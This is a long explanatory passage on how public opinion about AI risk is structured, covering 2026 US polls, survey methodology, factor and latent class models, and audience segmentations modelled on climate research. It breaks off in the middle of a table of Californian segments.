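# How public opinion on AI risk is structured, and what that means for political strategy

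## What the polls say and what they leave open

Public opinion on AI risk is what ordinary people, as opposed to AI researchers, companies or officials, think about the harm AI might do and what governments should do to prevent it. The harms range from lost jobs and scams to human extinction. Most evidence about these views comes from sample surveys, mostly American, and it usually reaches politicians and journalists as a support figure, the percentage of respondents who back a policy or statement in one survey question. Support figures for restraining AI are high, but it is much less clear what sort of public gives these answers. Anyone who wants to act on the figures politically has to know that, or at least guess.

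Four American pollsters published such figures between 18 September and 21 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. The most alarming headline came from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, which adds up to the 73% in the title. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Respondents also backed, by 86% to 9%, requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Given four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

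CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* had reached a similar result earlier in September: Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the speed is about right and 8% said it is too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Majorities of both parties think development is too fast, but more Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) do, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The last of these polls, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 66% want more regulation and 12% want less.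 Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents, and even among people who say they love the technology it was 57%.

The polls agree on the direction of opinion but leave open how one person's answers fit together. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents to the Quinnipiac survey thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first. But 69% of the same sample thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how respondents rank that aim against safety.

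If *a* percent of a sample give one answer and *b* percent give another, the share who give both must lie between *a* + *b* − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two numbers. For 81% and 69%, the range is 50% to 69%, so at least about half of American adults hold both of the opinions that President Trump and the advocates of a slowdown set against each other. For concern about human survival (73%) and support for safety standards (86%), the range is 59% to 73%, so between 13% and 27% of adults want the standards without being concerned about survival, presumably for some other reason.

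### Ten people, three questions

Public opinion could still be structured in many different ways within these limits. In an invented example, a pollster asks everyone in three towns of ten people each whether they worry that AI will take jobs, whether they worry that AI could cause human extinction, and whether they support a ban on building more powerful AI. The table lists the questions to which each person answered yes.

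| Respondent | Ashton | Burton | Colton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | jobs, extinction, ban | jobs | jobs, extinction |
| 2 | jobs, extinction, ban | jobs | jobs, ban |
| 3 | jobs, extinction, ban | jobs | extinction |
| 4 | jobs, extinction | jobs | jobs |
| 5 | jobs, extinction | jobs | jobs, extinction, ban |
| 6 | jobs | jobs, extinction | ban |
| 7 | jobs | jobs, extinction | jobs, extinction |
| 8 | none | extinction, ban | jobs |
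| 9 | none | extinction, ban | extinction |
| 10 | none | extinction, ban | jobs |
| **Total** | **jobs 7, extinction 5, ban 3** | **jobs 7, extinction 5, ban 3** | **jobs 7, extinction 5, ban 3** |

In each town, 70% worry about jobs, half worry about extinction and 30% want a ban, so a newspaper would print the same story about all three. But in Ashton, everyone who wants the ban has both worries, and three people have neither. In Burton, everybody has at least one worry, and nobody who wants the ban worries about jobs. In Colton, one answer does little to predict another, and respondent 6 wants a ban but has neither worry.

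Political scientists use the term "constraint" for how well a person's opinion on one question predicts their opinion on another. Constraint is high in Ashton and Burton, though it takes a different form in each, and low in Colton. Support figures reported separately for each question can't show which town was polled, no matter how many questions are asked.

Each town represents one reading of the American figures. Ashton illustrates the single-scale view, on which people differ mainly in how concerned they are about AI and hardly at all in the kind of concern they have. The Quinnipiac totals are at least consistent with this view, since the percentages fall as the demand gets harsher: 91% think guardrails are important, 86% want independent standards, 77% want to slow down or stop, and 30% want to stop. If this view is right, a campaigner should find whatever raises concern in general, use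 it on everybody, and ask for the strictest measure that enough people would accept at their current level of concern.

On the second reading, the public is like Burton. People hold packages of views, meaning opinions on different questions that tend to go together, and an analyst can sort respondents into segments with similar answers. Some poll results support this too, at least on the surface. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. When Navigator Research asked respondents for their top two concerns, no concern reached half. Safety and security was picked by 44%, the economy by 35% and the effect on society by 35%. A campaigner who believed in packages would build a coalition, using different arguments and perhaps different policies for different segments, and would check that the pitch to one did not repel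 another.

The third reading is that many of the answers are loosely held. Some may be nonattitudes, answers from people who had no opinion before the interviewer asked. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67% of Americans in favour of a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". That is more than twice the 30% who chose to stop when Quinnipiac also offered milder options. A campaigner who accepted this reading would treat the 86% as provisional, since an opponent's framing or a party leader might undo it, and would try to make people's opinions firmer before relying on them.

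But the gap between 67% and 30% does not prove that these opinions are loosely held. The two surveys were a year apart, and a consistent person can accept a pause when it is the only option and still prefer a slowdown. Similarly, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. By the arithmetic above, more than a third must have supported both. They may not have thought about the difference between going slowly and halting, or they may have welcomed either.

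Closed questions also hide ambivalence, which means holding strong positive and strong negative views of the same thing at once, rather than being neutral. Navigator Research found 26% equally hopeful and anxious about AI, but that group includes both people who are deeply torn and people who are mildly indifferent. *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) used recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults for this reason, arguing that multiple-choice questions flatten contradictions "into a single data point". The polling firm has a commercial interest in this method, but the criticism is fair.

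The three readings are compatible. A minority might hold firm packages of opinions while everyone else improvises, and both groups might also vary along a general scale of concern. It is also unclear whether any of these opinions matter much compared with other issues. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of the 1,502 registered voters in a September poll thought AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last of the 13 issues listed.

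### How a poll is made

Choosing between the readings requires some idea of what a survey can and cannot measure, as well as the support figures. Pollsters survey different populations. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC interviewed adults, while others interview registered voters or people they judge likely to vote.

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. In a random sample, or probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected. AP-NORC draws on a standing pool of people whom NORC recruited this way, and interviews them online or by telephone. Opt-in panels, whose members sign up themselves, often for small rewards, are quick and cheap. For *AI Toplines* (2026), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels in two days. It adjusted the results for whether respondents had passed attention checks, which catch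 people who click through without reading.

No sample matches its population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose half of the respondents have a university degree but only 35% of the population does. The pollster then counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3, so that graduates make up 35% of the weighted sample. AP-NORC (2026) weights its sample to match figures from the Current Population Survey, a large government survey, and turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election. CBS News (2026), with the polling firm YouGov, weights on gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote.

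Weighting can only correct for traits whose true distribution the pollster knows, and this matters more for AI than for most subjects. Navigator Research found that frequent AI users were more hopeful than anxious (40% to 26%), while infrequent users and non-users were far more anxious than hopeful (58% to 11%). If people who join online panels are more likely than the public to use chatbots, a sample can match the population on age and education and still overstate how hopeful people are about AI.

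The margin of error expresses how far a poll result may differ from the true figure because the pollster questioned a sample and not everybody. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is one half, at roughly 98/√*n* percentage points. Weighting widens the margin because a few heavily weighted people can have a large effect on the result, and statisticians measure this loss of precision with a design effect. The survey behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 1,330 respondents, which would give a margin of 2.7 points without weighting. Its design effect of 1.68 multiplies that by √1.68, or about 1.3, giving 3.5 points, the same margin as a simple random sample of about 790 people.

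A margin of error of a few points hardly matters for totals such as 86% against 9%, but margins matter a good deal for segments. A segment with a tenth of Quinnipiac's 1,202 respondents would have about 120 people, and any percentage within it would have a margin of about nine points, which weighting would increase. The margin is also less certain for opt-in panels, because the formula assumes random selection and the pollster has to hope that weighting makes up for its absence.

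The margin of error also doesn't cover the effects of the question itself. Fox News warns in its polls that wording and order can influence results, and the list of permitted answers can too. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offered "not sure" as an answer in February, and 16% chose it. "Too quickly" drew 63%, almost exactly AP-NORC's figure for the autumn, but only 19% called the pace about right and 2% too slow, compared with 27% and 8% in AP-NORC's survey. The comparison is rough because the surveys were seven months apart, but the explicit "not sure" option seems to have drawn mainly people who would otherwise have called the pace acceptable or slow.

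Finally, pollsters can repeat a survey in two ways. A repeated cross-section asks the same questions of new people each time, while a panel survey asks the same people again. The word "panel" can mislead, because a pollster can also draw a fresh sample from a standing panel each time without following anyone. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's second *Artificial Intelligence* report (2026) gives its totals for February–March and June–July side by side. Such totals show whether opinion as a whole has changed, but not which people changed their minds.

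Pew Research Center (2026) has asked for years whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 52% in the summer of 2023 and 52% in June 2026, and it stayed within two points of that in between. The total would be this steady if the same half of the country had been concerned throughout, but also if a fifth of the public had become more concerned while another fifth had become less concerned, or if many people had picked an answer more or less at random each time. Telling these cases apart requires interviewing the same people repeatedly.

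## The view that people differ mainly in how concerned they are

If the single-scale view is right, knowing roughly how concerned a person is about AI is enough to guess most of their other answers. This was true in the invented town of Ashton, and real respondents resemble its inhabitants in several ways.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States and future generations. Average agreement ranged from 3.9 for extinction to 5.1 for future generations, so people did not regard these as the same danger. But those who gave a high answer to one question usually gave high answers to the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent a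 set of answers is, was 0.88 out of a possible 1. With four questions, that implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between pairs of questions, which is high for single survey questions.

Americans also seem to make few distinctions between uses of AI. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues asked 3,524 adults in spring 2021 about AI in general and in six settings, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Support for using AI and support for regulating it were each largely similar across the six. Respondents also made little distinction between what AI would do for them and what it would do for society. People might answer this way because they apply a general feeling about AI to whatever setting they are asked about, or because they have never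 thought about the settings separately.

### One trait behind many answers

The single-scale view has a standard mathematical form, the one-factor model. In words, an answer equals a loading times a trait, plus error:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s answer to question *j*. The person's trait *θ*ᵢ might be general concern about AI. The question's loading *λ*ⱼ expresses how closely answers to it follow the trait. The error *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the answer, from a misread word to an opinion about that question alone. Latent class analysis instead assumes a few unobserved groups rather than a trait that varies by degrees. If researchers scale all the variables to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two questions should equal the product of their loadings, which they can check.

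Grassini (2023), in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, reports the numbers needed for this check. In the study, 230 British adults rated whether AI will improve their lives (loading 0.89), whether it will improve their work (0.86), whether they will use it (0.82) and whether it is positive for humanity (0.78). Multiplying the first two loadings gives 0.77, which matches the actual correlation between those two questions. For all six pairs of questions, the product is within 0.04 of the actual correlation, so one number per person accounts for these answers very well.

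Researchers often average a person's answers into an index instead of estimating the trait itself. They first reverse the answers that point the other way, which on a scale from 1 to 7 means subtracting them from 8. Bullock and colleagues' index of support for a slowdown combines support for public campaigns to slow AI down (4.88 on average), support for government regulation that does so (4.90), and opposition to such regulation (3.40, or 4.60 once reversed). The index therefore averages 4.79.

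An index measures a trait more reliably than a single question does, because the errors in individual answers partly cancel out. One of the four questions about harm would have a reliability of about 0.65 on its own, meaning that roughly two-thirds of the variation in answers reflects the trait, while the four together reach 0.88. An index also makes it easy to compare populations and dates. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, gave their 12-statement questionnaire, the ATTARI-12, to 150 German students twice, about a month apart. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, so the questionnaire measures something more lasting than a passing mood.

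### How many factors the questionnaires found

The published questionnaires support the single-scale view less than their summaries suggest. Grassini started with five statements, including "I think AI technology is a threat to humans". Even after reverse-scoring, that statement's correlations with the others were only 0.15 to 0.34, and the analysis produced two factors when it was included. Grassini dropped it, and the remaining four statements, which became the AIAS-4, formed a single factor both in Britain and in a second sample of 300 Americans. This is a sensible way to make a short and reliable questionnaire, but the AIAS-4 is poor evidence about AI risk because it has one dimension partly as a result of losing its only statement about danger.

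Stein and colleagues also wanted a one-dimensional questionnaire, but they kept negative statements in theirs, the ATTARI-12, which has six favourable and six unfavourable statements. A one-factor model fitted the answers of 490 Americans badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.85, when researchers usually want at least 0.95. The index rose to 0.98 when they added a second factor for the unfavourable statements alone. The general factor still accounted for 79% of the variation the statements shared. Stein and colleagues attribute the other 21% to wording, because they think people respond a little differently to negative phrasing whatever it is about.

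The second factor in the ATTARI-12 may be an effect of how its statements are worded. Some people agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire, so they will endorse both hopes and fears about AI without feeling torn. But the negatively worded statements in the ATTARI-12 are also the ones that express a negative view of AI. The same second factor would appear if people's fear of AI varied to some extent independently of their liking for it, and we can't tell from the fit statistics which explanation is right.

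Other questionnaires have two factors by design. The five-item ATAI separates acceptance from fear. Schepman and Rodway's General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 12 positive and 8 negative statements. *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* explains that each set has its own score. Stein and colleagues object to such divisions, arguing that the two halves of the GAAIS merely cover opposite ends of one spectrum.

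If people differed mainly in how concerned they are, adding the positive and negative halves of the questionnaire together would lose little information, and some researchers do add them. *Mechanisms of nurses’ AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* combines all 20 statements into a total between 20 and 100. Among these Chinese nurses, Cronbach's alpha was 0.952 for the positive half and 0.955 for the negative half, but only 0.903 for the whole, even though a longer questionnaire normally has a higher alpha. Assuming that the statements vary about equally, these figures imply a correlation of roughly zero between the halves. In this sample, then, how much good a nurse expected from AI was almost no guide to how much harm the nurse expected, and the total score combines two things that had little to do with each other. A habit of agreeing with everything could explain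 some of this, and nurses are not the general public.

### Two people with the same score

A combined index can't distinguish neutrality from ambivalence. In an invented example, Nora and Omar rate four statements from 1 to 7. Nora has no strong feelings about AI, and Omar has strong positive and negative feelings, yet the index could give them the same score.

| Statement | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
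| AI will improve medicine | 4 | 7 |
| AI will make my life easier | 4 | 7 |
| AI will destroy many jobs | 4 (reversed: 4) | 7 (reversed: 1) |
| AI may escape human control | 4 (reversed: 4) | 7 (reversed: 1) |
| **Index** | **4** | **4** |

If *H* is a person's average on the hopeful statements and *F* is their average on the fearful ones, the index is (*H* + 8 − *F*)/2, or 4 + (*H* − *F*)/2. The index depends only on the difference between hope and fear, so it does not record their sum, which is 8 for Nora and 14 for Omar. Separate scores for hope and fear would preserve that information.

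Navigator Research's "equally hopeful and anxious" group mixes Noras with Omars in the same way. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) leaves the corresponding group out of its chart.

Many people seem to be like Omar, both excited and nervous about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found almost equal numbers of people excited and nervous, and noted that in many cases they are the same people. The Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) describes this overlap as increasing, although the totals have moved little since 2023. The Ipsos survey covers 32 countries, so it is only indirect evidence about Americans. A German survey gives an idea of the group's size, because it let people say whether they saw AI as a risk, an opportunity or both. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli,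 2025) fitted a model to the survey's 1,506 telephone interviews from June 2023, in which 42% say risk, 37% opportunity and 21% both. People have to choose "both" deliberately, so it is harder to dismiss those who do as people who agree with everything.

### Differences between topics and differences between people

The strongest-looking statistic on hopes and fears about AI also comes from Germany. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 adults to each rate a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as driving cars, making political decisions or improving our health. They rated each statement for risk, for usefulness and for whether it was positive or negative overall. Perceived risk and perceived benefit together explained 96.4% of the variance in the overall ratings. Dolan (2025),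 in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, reported this as over 96% of the variation in how people evaluated each scenario. A reader could easily conclude that individual Germans' opinions of AI are almost perfectly predictable.

But the 96% refers to variation between topics, not between people. Brauner and colleagues averaged the ratings that each statement received from about 230 people, then analysed the 71 averages. Their result concerns why Germans on average dislike the prospect of criminals misusing AI (−66 on a scale from −100 to +100) and rather like the prospect of AI improving their health (+24). Averaging over that many people removes nearly all the disagreement among them. If all 1,100 respondents had held identical opinions, the topics would still have differed and the percentage could have been just as high. So it is not evidence about whether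 people differ along one scale, two scales or none.

Brauner and colleagues also averaged each person's 15 ratings, and the resulting comparison of 1,100 people is the one that bears on the single-scale view. People's overall verdicts correlated at 0.87 with perceived benefit and at −0.71 with perceived risk. Together with the correlation between risk and benefit, these figures imply that perceived risk and benefit explain about 80% of the variation in verdicts between people, which is less than the earlier 96% but still a great deal.

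The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, which was −0.64, matters more for the single-scale view. People who see more risk in AI tend to see less benefit, as the view predicts. But the square of 0.64 is 0.41, so perceived risk accounts for only about two-fifths of the variation in perceived benefit. Some of the rest is measurement error, though probably not all of it. Respondents marked a point between two opposite words, such as "useful" and "useless", rather than agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so a habit of agreeing can't explain why the correlation falls short of −1. On this evidence, German public opinion has two closely related but distinct dimensions. Age, gender and two measures of people's readiness for technology and AI explained less than 10% of the variation in risk, benefit or the overall verdict, so demographic categories can't replace asking people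 about both risk and benefit.

### Which attitudes go with support for rules

A second dimension would matter little if hope and fear had the same consequences for policy. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested part of this with a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together. In their model, background and values influence perceived benefit, and all three influence support for using AI, for managing it carefully and for government regulation. Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for use, but it predicted support for careful management or regulation much less strongly.

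Some groups held combinations of views that do not fit on a single scale of concern. Older and more conservative Americans saw less benefit in AI and were less willing to see it used, but they were also less supportive of government regulation. People with high incomes, city dwellers and those in analytical jobs expected more benefit for themselves and supported the use of AI more, but they were also more in favour of management and regulation. The views of 425 students on an online master's programme, most of whom worked in technology, do not fit a single scale either. On a five-point scale, they were 1.17 points more favourable to using AI than the public was, but their support for government regulation was practically the same (a difference of 0.02), and they were somewhat more in favour of careful management.

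The data are from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the direction of influence is an assumption of the model. People may see benefits in AI because they already support it. Still, the pattern in the groups doesn't depend on that assumption. A campaigner who persuades people that AI is less useful than they thought has not necessarily persuaded them that it should be regulated.

Fear is much more closely connected with support for restrictions. In Bullock and colleagues' models of support for slowing AI down and for banning some advanced systems, demographic variables, political orientation and exposure to AI explained only 6% to 8% of the variation. Adding three kinds of trust raised this to 28% for slowdowns and 20% for bans, and adding an index of perceived risk raised both to 46%. With the other variables held constant, one standard deviation more perceived risk (about 1.6 points out of 7) went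 with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown (about 0.8 points) and 0.59 more for bans (about 1.0 point). Political orientation made no significant difference to either once perceived risk was in the model. This is the strongest evidence for the single-scale view, provided that the scale measures perceived danger and not a general liking for AI.

Trust also predicts support for these policies, which complicates the view that people differ mainly in how concerned they are. Among people with the same perceived risk, those who trusted AI systems more were less supportive of both slowdowns and bans, and those who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowdowns. Those who trusted government more were more supportive of both policies, with coefficients of 0.16 for slowdowns and 0.12 for bans. On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either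 policy, because people who trust government also tend to trust AI and AI companies, and the opposite associations cancel out unless the model separates them. The result for government also depends partly on how trust was measured, since two of the three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. With a plain question about trust, both coefficients fell to 0.08. Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show that a change in worry or trust would change anyone's support.

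Cremaschi and colleagues allowed for more complicated connections by using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run between answers and the probability of each answer depends directly only on those with arrows pointing to it. An algorithm looks for the arrows that best fit the data, within limits the researchers set (an opinion about AI can't influence a person's age, for example). Whether people thought AI would make everyday life easier accounted for 50% of the variation in whether they called AI a risk or an opportunity, and 41% of the variation in fear that it would become uncontrollable. These results fit a single scale, but the results for regulation don't. The same belief accounted for 0.0% of the variation in support for legal requirements, and fear of uncontrollable AI accounted for only 0.4%. People's opinion of the European Union's planned rules (33%), their voting intention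 (13%) and whether they had come across AI in the media (12%) accounted for far more.

The zeros mean less than they seem to, because 90% of Germans wanted legal requirements, which left little variation to explain. The same problem would arise with independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans want. Concern did matter on a question that divided people more. Of those who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the European rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

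Cremaschi and colleagues then fitted separate networks to people who saw risks in AI and people who saw opportunities, and included those who said "both" in each. Voting intention was directly linked to support for legal requirements only in the risk network. If that difference is real, adding a second trait to the factor model won't be enough, because the model gives each question the same loadings for everyone, while the connections between opinions depend on who is answering.

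## The view that the public falls into distinct groups

If opinions are connected differently in different people, a general concern score will misdescribe many of them, and it makes more sense to look for segments. In the invented town of Burton, for example, the people who wanted a ban were not the people who worried about jobs. Academics, pollsters and campaigners have published several segmentations of opinion on AI since 2020. The best-known model for this kind of work comes from research on climate change.

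### The Six Americas of climate opinion

In autumn 2008, researchers from Yale and George Mason University surveyed 2,164 American adults about global warming. They sorted the respondents into six segments using 36 of the survey's 306 variables, which they chose to cover beliefs, involvement in the issue, behaviour and preferred responses. *Global Warming's Six Americas 2009* (Maibach, Roser-Renouf and Leiserowitz, 2009) presented the segments as six separate audiences. *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2011) gives the segment averages, some of which appear below on scales from 1 to 4.

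| Segment | Share of adults | Worry | Thought given to the issue | Support for nine policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 18% | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.44 |
| Concerned | 33% | 3.08 | 2.75 | 3.09 |
| Cautious | 19% | 2.44 | 2.22 | 2.80 |
| Disengaged | 12% | 2.31 | 1.71 | 2.68 |
| Doubtful | 11% | 1.56 | 2.19 | 2.39 |
| Dismissive | 7% | 1.12 | 2.82 | 2.00 |

The segments are the most famous example of distinct groups, but they also fit a single scale fairly well. Worry and support for policies fall at every step from the Alarmed to the Dismissive. Maibach and colleagues call the segments a continuum, and in one analysis they numbered them from 1 to 6 and used the number as a scale. That number accounted for 41% of the variation in support for the nine policies, compared with 12% for political ideology and 1% for demographic variables. The comparison slightly overstates the segments' advantage,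 since some of the 36 questions that define them already asked how much the government, companies and citizens should do.

The scale doesn't measure how much people have thought about the subject. The Dismissive had given global warming slightly more thought than the Concerned, and the Disengaged had given it the least. The Disengaged were also the most likely to say they could easily change their minds. A campaigner might well treat the Disengaged differently from the Cautious, who are about as worried.

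Maibach and colleagues divided the public into segments to help organisations choose their audiences. They advised organisations that wanted policy advocates to recruit among the Alarmed, only about a quarter of whom had contacted an elected official in the past year. They recommended the Concerned to organisations that worked through consumer pressure. They thought the Dismissive a poor audience for messages about global warming but a promising one for messages about saving energy, which that segment supported. Maibach (2010) presented the idea to a conference of energy-efficiency planners in *On this we all agree*, using characters such as "Alarmed Alice" to represent the segments.

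The Center for American Progress used the segmentation more crudely. Its *Global Warming's Six Americas* combined the Alarmed and the Concerned into a single support figure, describing the resulting 51% of adults as poised to vote on the issue. State of the Planet's *Communicating with the Six Americas of Climate Change* credits the study with helping communicators tell their audiences apart. But in 2011 Maibach and colleagues were still unsure whether organisations could or would target the segments, because most still addressed the public as a whole.

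The segment sizes were at least repeatable over short periods. Two national samples answered the same questions within a month of each other, and no segment's size differed by more than three percentage points between them. Over longer periods the sizes did change. The Alarmed shrank sharply between autumn 2008 and late 2009, then partly recovered by the middle of 2010. Because each survey drew a new sample, stable sizes don't show that the same people stayed in each segment.

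### How latent class analysis finds groups

Maibach and colleagues used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population consists of a few groups that nobody can observe directly. Each group makes up some share of the population, and its members have a certain probability of giving each answer to each question. For example, 90% of one group might say yes to a question, compared with 30% of another. The method also assumes that answers are independent within each group, so knowing a member's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another.

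Let *π*ₖ be the share of the population in group *k*, and let *q*₁ₖ, *q*₂ₖ and so on be the probabilities that a member of that group gives the answers a particular respondent gave to the first question, the second question and so on. The independence assumption lets us multiply them. The probability that someone chosen at random belongs to group *k* and gives this set of answers is

*π*ₖ × *q*₁ₖ × *q*₂ₖ × …

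Summing this product over all groups gives the share of the population that would answer this way. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the respondent belongs to group *k* is the product for that group divided by that sum.

In an invented example, 40% of a population belong to a wary group and 60% to a relaxed group. Of the wary, 90% say AI may escape human control and 80% support a ban on more powerful AI. Of the relaxed, 30% and 10% do. Dana says that AI may escape human control but opposes the ban. The calculation for each group is:

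- Wary: 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.072
- Relaxed: 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.162

The sum is 0.234, so the probability that Dana is wary is 0.072/0.234, or 31%, and the probability that she is relaxed is 69%. The same calculation works for all four combinations of answers.

| May escape control? | Support a ban? | Share of population | Probability of being wary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30.6% | 94% |
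| Yes | No | 23.4% | 31% |
| No | Yes | 7.4% | 43% |
| No | No | 38.6% | 2% |

An analyst who had to assign each person to one group would count Dana as relaxed, and the published list would not show that her case was doubtful. Nearly a third of people in this population give one of the two combinations of answers that leave real doubt.

The example also shows how groups can account for constraint. In the whole population, 54% fear that AI may escape control and 38% support the ban. If the two answers were independent, about 21% of people would say yes to both, but 31% do. The model explains the whole excess by the mixture of two groups, just as the one-factor model would explain it by a trait. If members of the wary group also differed in how wary they were, their answers would still be correlated within the group, and the analyst would usually add another group.

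In a real survey, nobody knows the shares and probabilities beforehand. A computer starts from a guess, works out each respondent's probability of belonging to each group, uses those probabilities to revise the guess, and repeats this until the model stops improving. The procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Maibach and colleagues ran it from 5,000 random starting points. Estimating the shares and probabilities takes more than the two questions used to classify Dana. Two yes/no questions yield only three independent percentages, but a model with two groups has five unknowns (one share and four answer probabilities). With a third question, there are seven percentages and seven unknowns.

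Analysts decide how many groups to use by comparing models with different numbers of groups, partly on statistical fit and partly on whether the groups make sense to them. They then invent names for the groups.

### Groups defined by hope and fear

Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, applied latent class analysis to opinion about AI itself. In February and March 2020, a national sample of 2,700 American adults rated from 1 to 7 how likely AI was to have each of ten effects. Five were benefits: strengthening the economy, increasing national security, improving people's health, reducing bias in human decisions and helping to fight terrorism. Five were risks: worsening inequality, giving some people too much power, threatening personal liberties, displacing workers and changing what it means to be human. Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations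 of Artificial Intelligence*, reports average ratings between 3.6 and 4.1 for the benefits and between 4.1 and 5.1 for the risks. Respondents rated job losses and some people gaining too much power as the most likely effects.

The analysis produced five segments. The negative (33%) saw more risk than benefit, the ambivalent (29%) saw a lot of both, and the tepid (24%) saw slightly more benefit than risk. The two small segments were the ambiguous (8%), who saw moderate amounts of both, and the indifferent (7%), who saw little of either.

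An index that subtracts fear from hope would put the ambivalent, the ambiguous and the indifferent close together in the middle. These groups make up more than two-fifths of the public and, like Nora and Omar, the two invented people with the same score, have little in common. Bao and colleagues also found no segment of the American public that expects great benefits and little harm, although a single scale of concern should have such people at one end.

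A supportive segment that sees high benefits and low risks does exist among people who work on AI. Bao repeated the analysis in March and April 2022 with 2,199 scientists who had published on AI and worked in the United States, and about 23% fell into this segment. Bao suggests that when laypeople think of AI's benefits, they also think of the risks. The comparison between scientists and the public is rough, because the two surveys were two years apart, the second analysis used only eight of the ten items, and Bao fitted the two models separately.

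The scientists' answers also suggest that ambivalent and indifferent people can want different things from government, even though both groups see risks and benefits as roughly balanced. Of the ambivalent scientists, 78% thought citizens should have a say in developing rules for AI, compared with 61% of those who leaned towards indifference. The ambivalent were also less inclined to agree that society is prepared for the effects of AI (1.96 on a five-point scale, against 2.46). However, the indifferent-leaning group has only about 130 members, and scientists are not typical of the public.

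The data on the public are from before ChatGPT, so the sizes of the segments have probably changed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) finds that American adults have mixed views of what AI will bring. That could be because many individuals are torn or because the public is divided into opposing camps.

### Segments made for campaigners

The *California AI Compass*, by the research company Diffusion, is explicitly modelled on the Six Americas. Diffusion surveyed 1,400 Californian adults between 29 April and 8 May 2025, with extra interviews among Black, Asian American and "tech-savvy" residents. It first used factor analysis to find which questions about values, worldviews, risks and feelings went together. It then used k-means clustering, which puts each respondent in the segment whose average answers are closest to their own. Unlike latent class analysis,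 k-means doesn't estimate how likely a person is to belong to each segment, so it would just assign someone like Dana to one of them. The analysts tried four, five and six clusters and chose five, which they found the clearest to interpret.

| Segment | Share | Main feeling about AI's future | Want strong laws | Would trust companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 72% excited | 48% | 37% |
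| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 68% excited | 70% | 24% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | 63% concerned | 69% | 17% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 75% concerned | 81% | 9% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 96% concerned | 82% | 6% |

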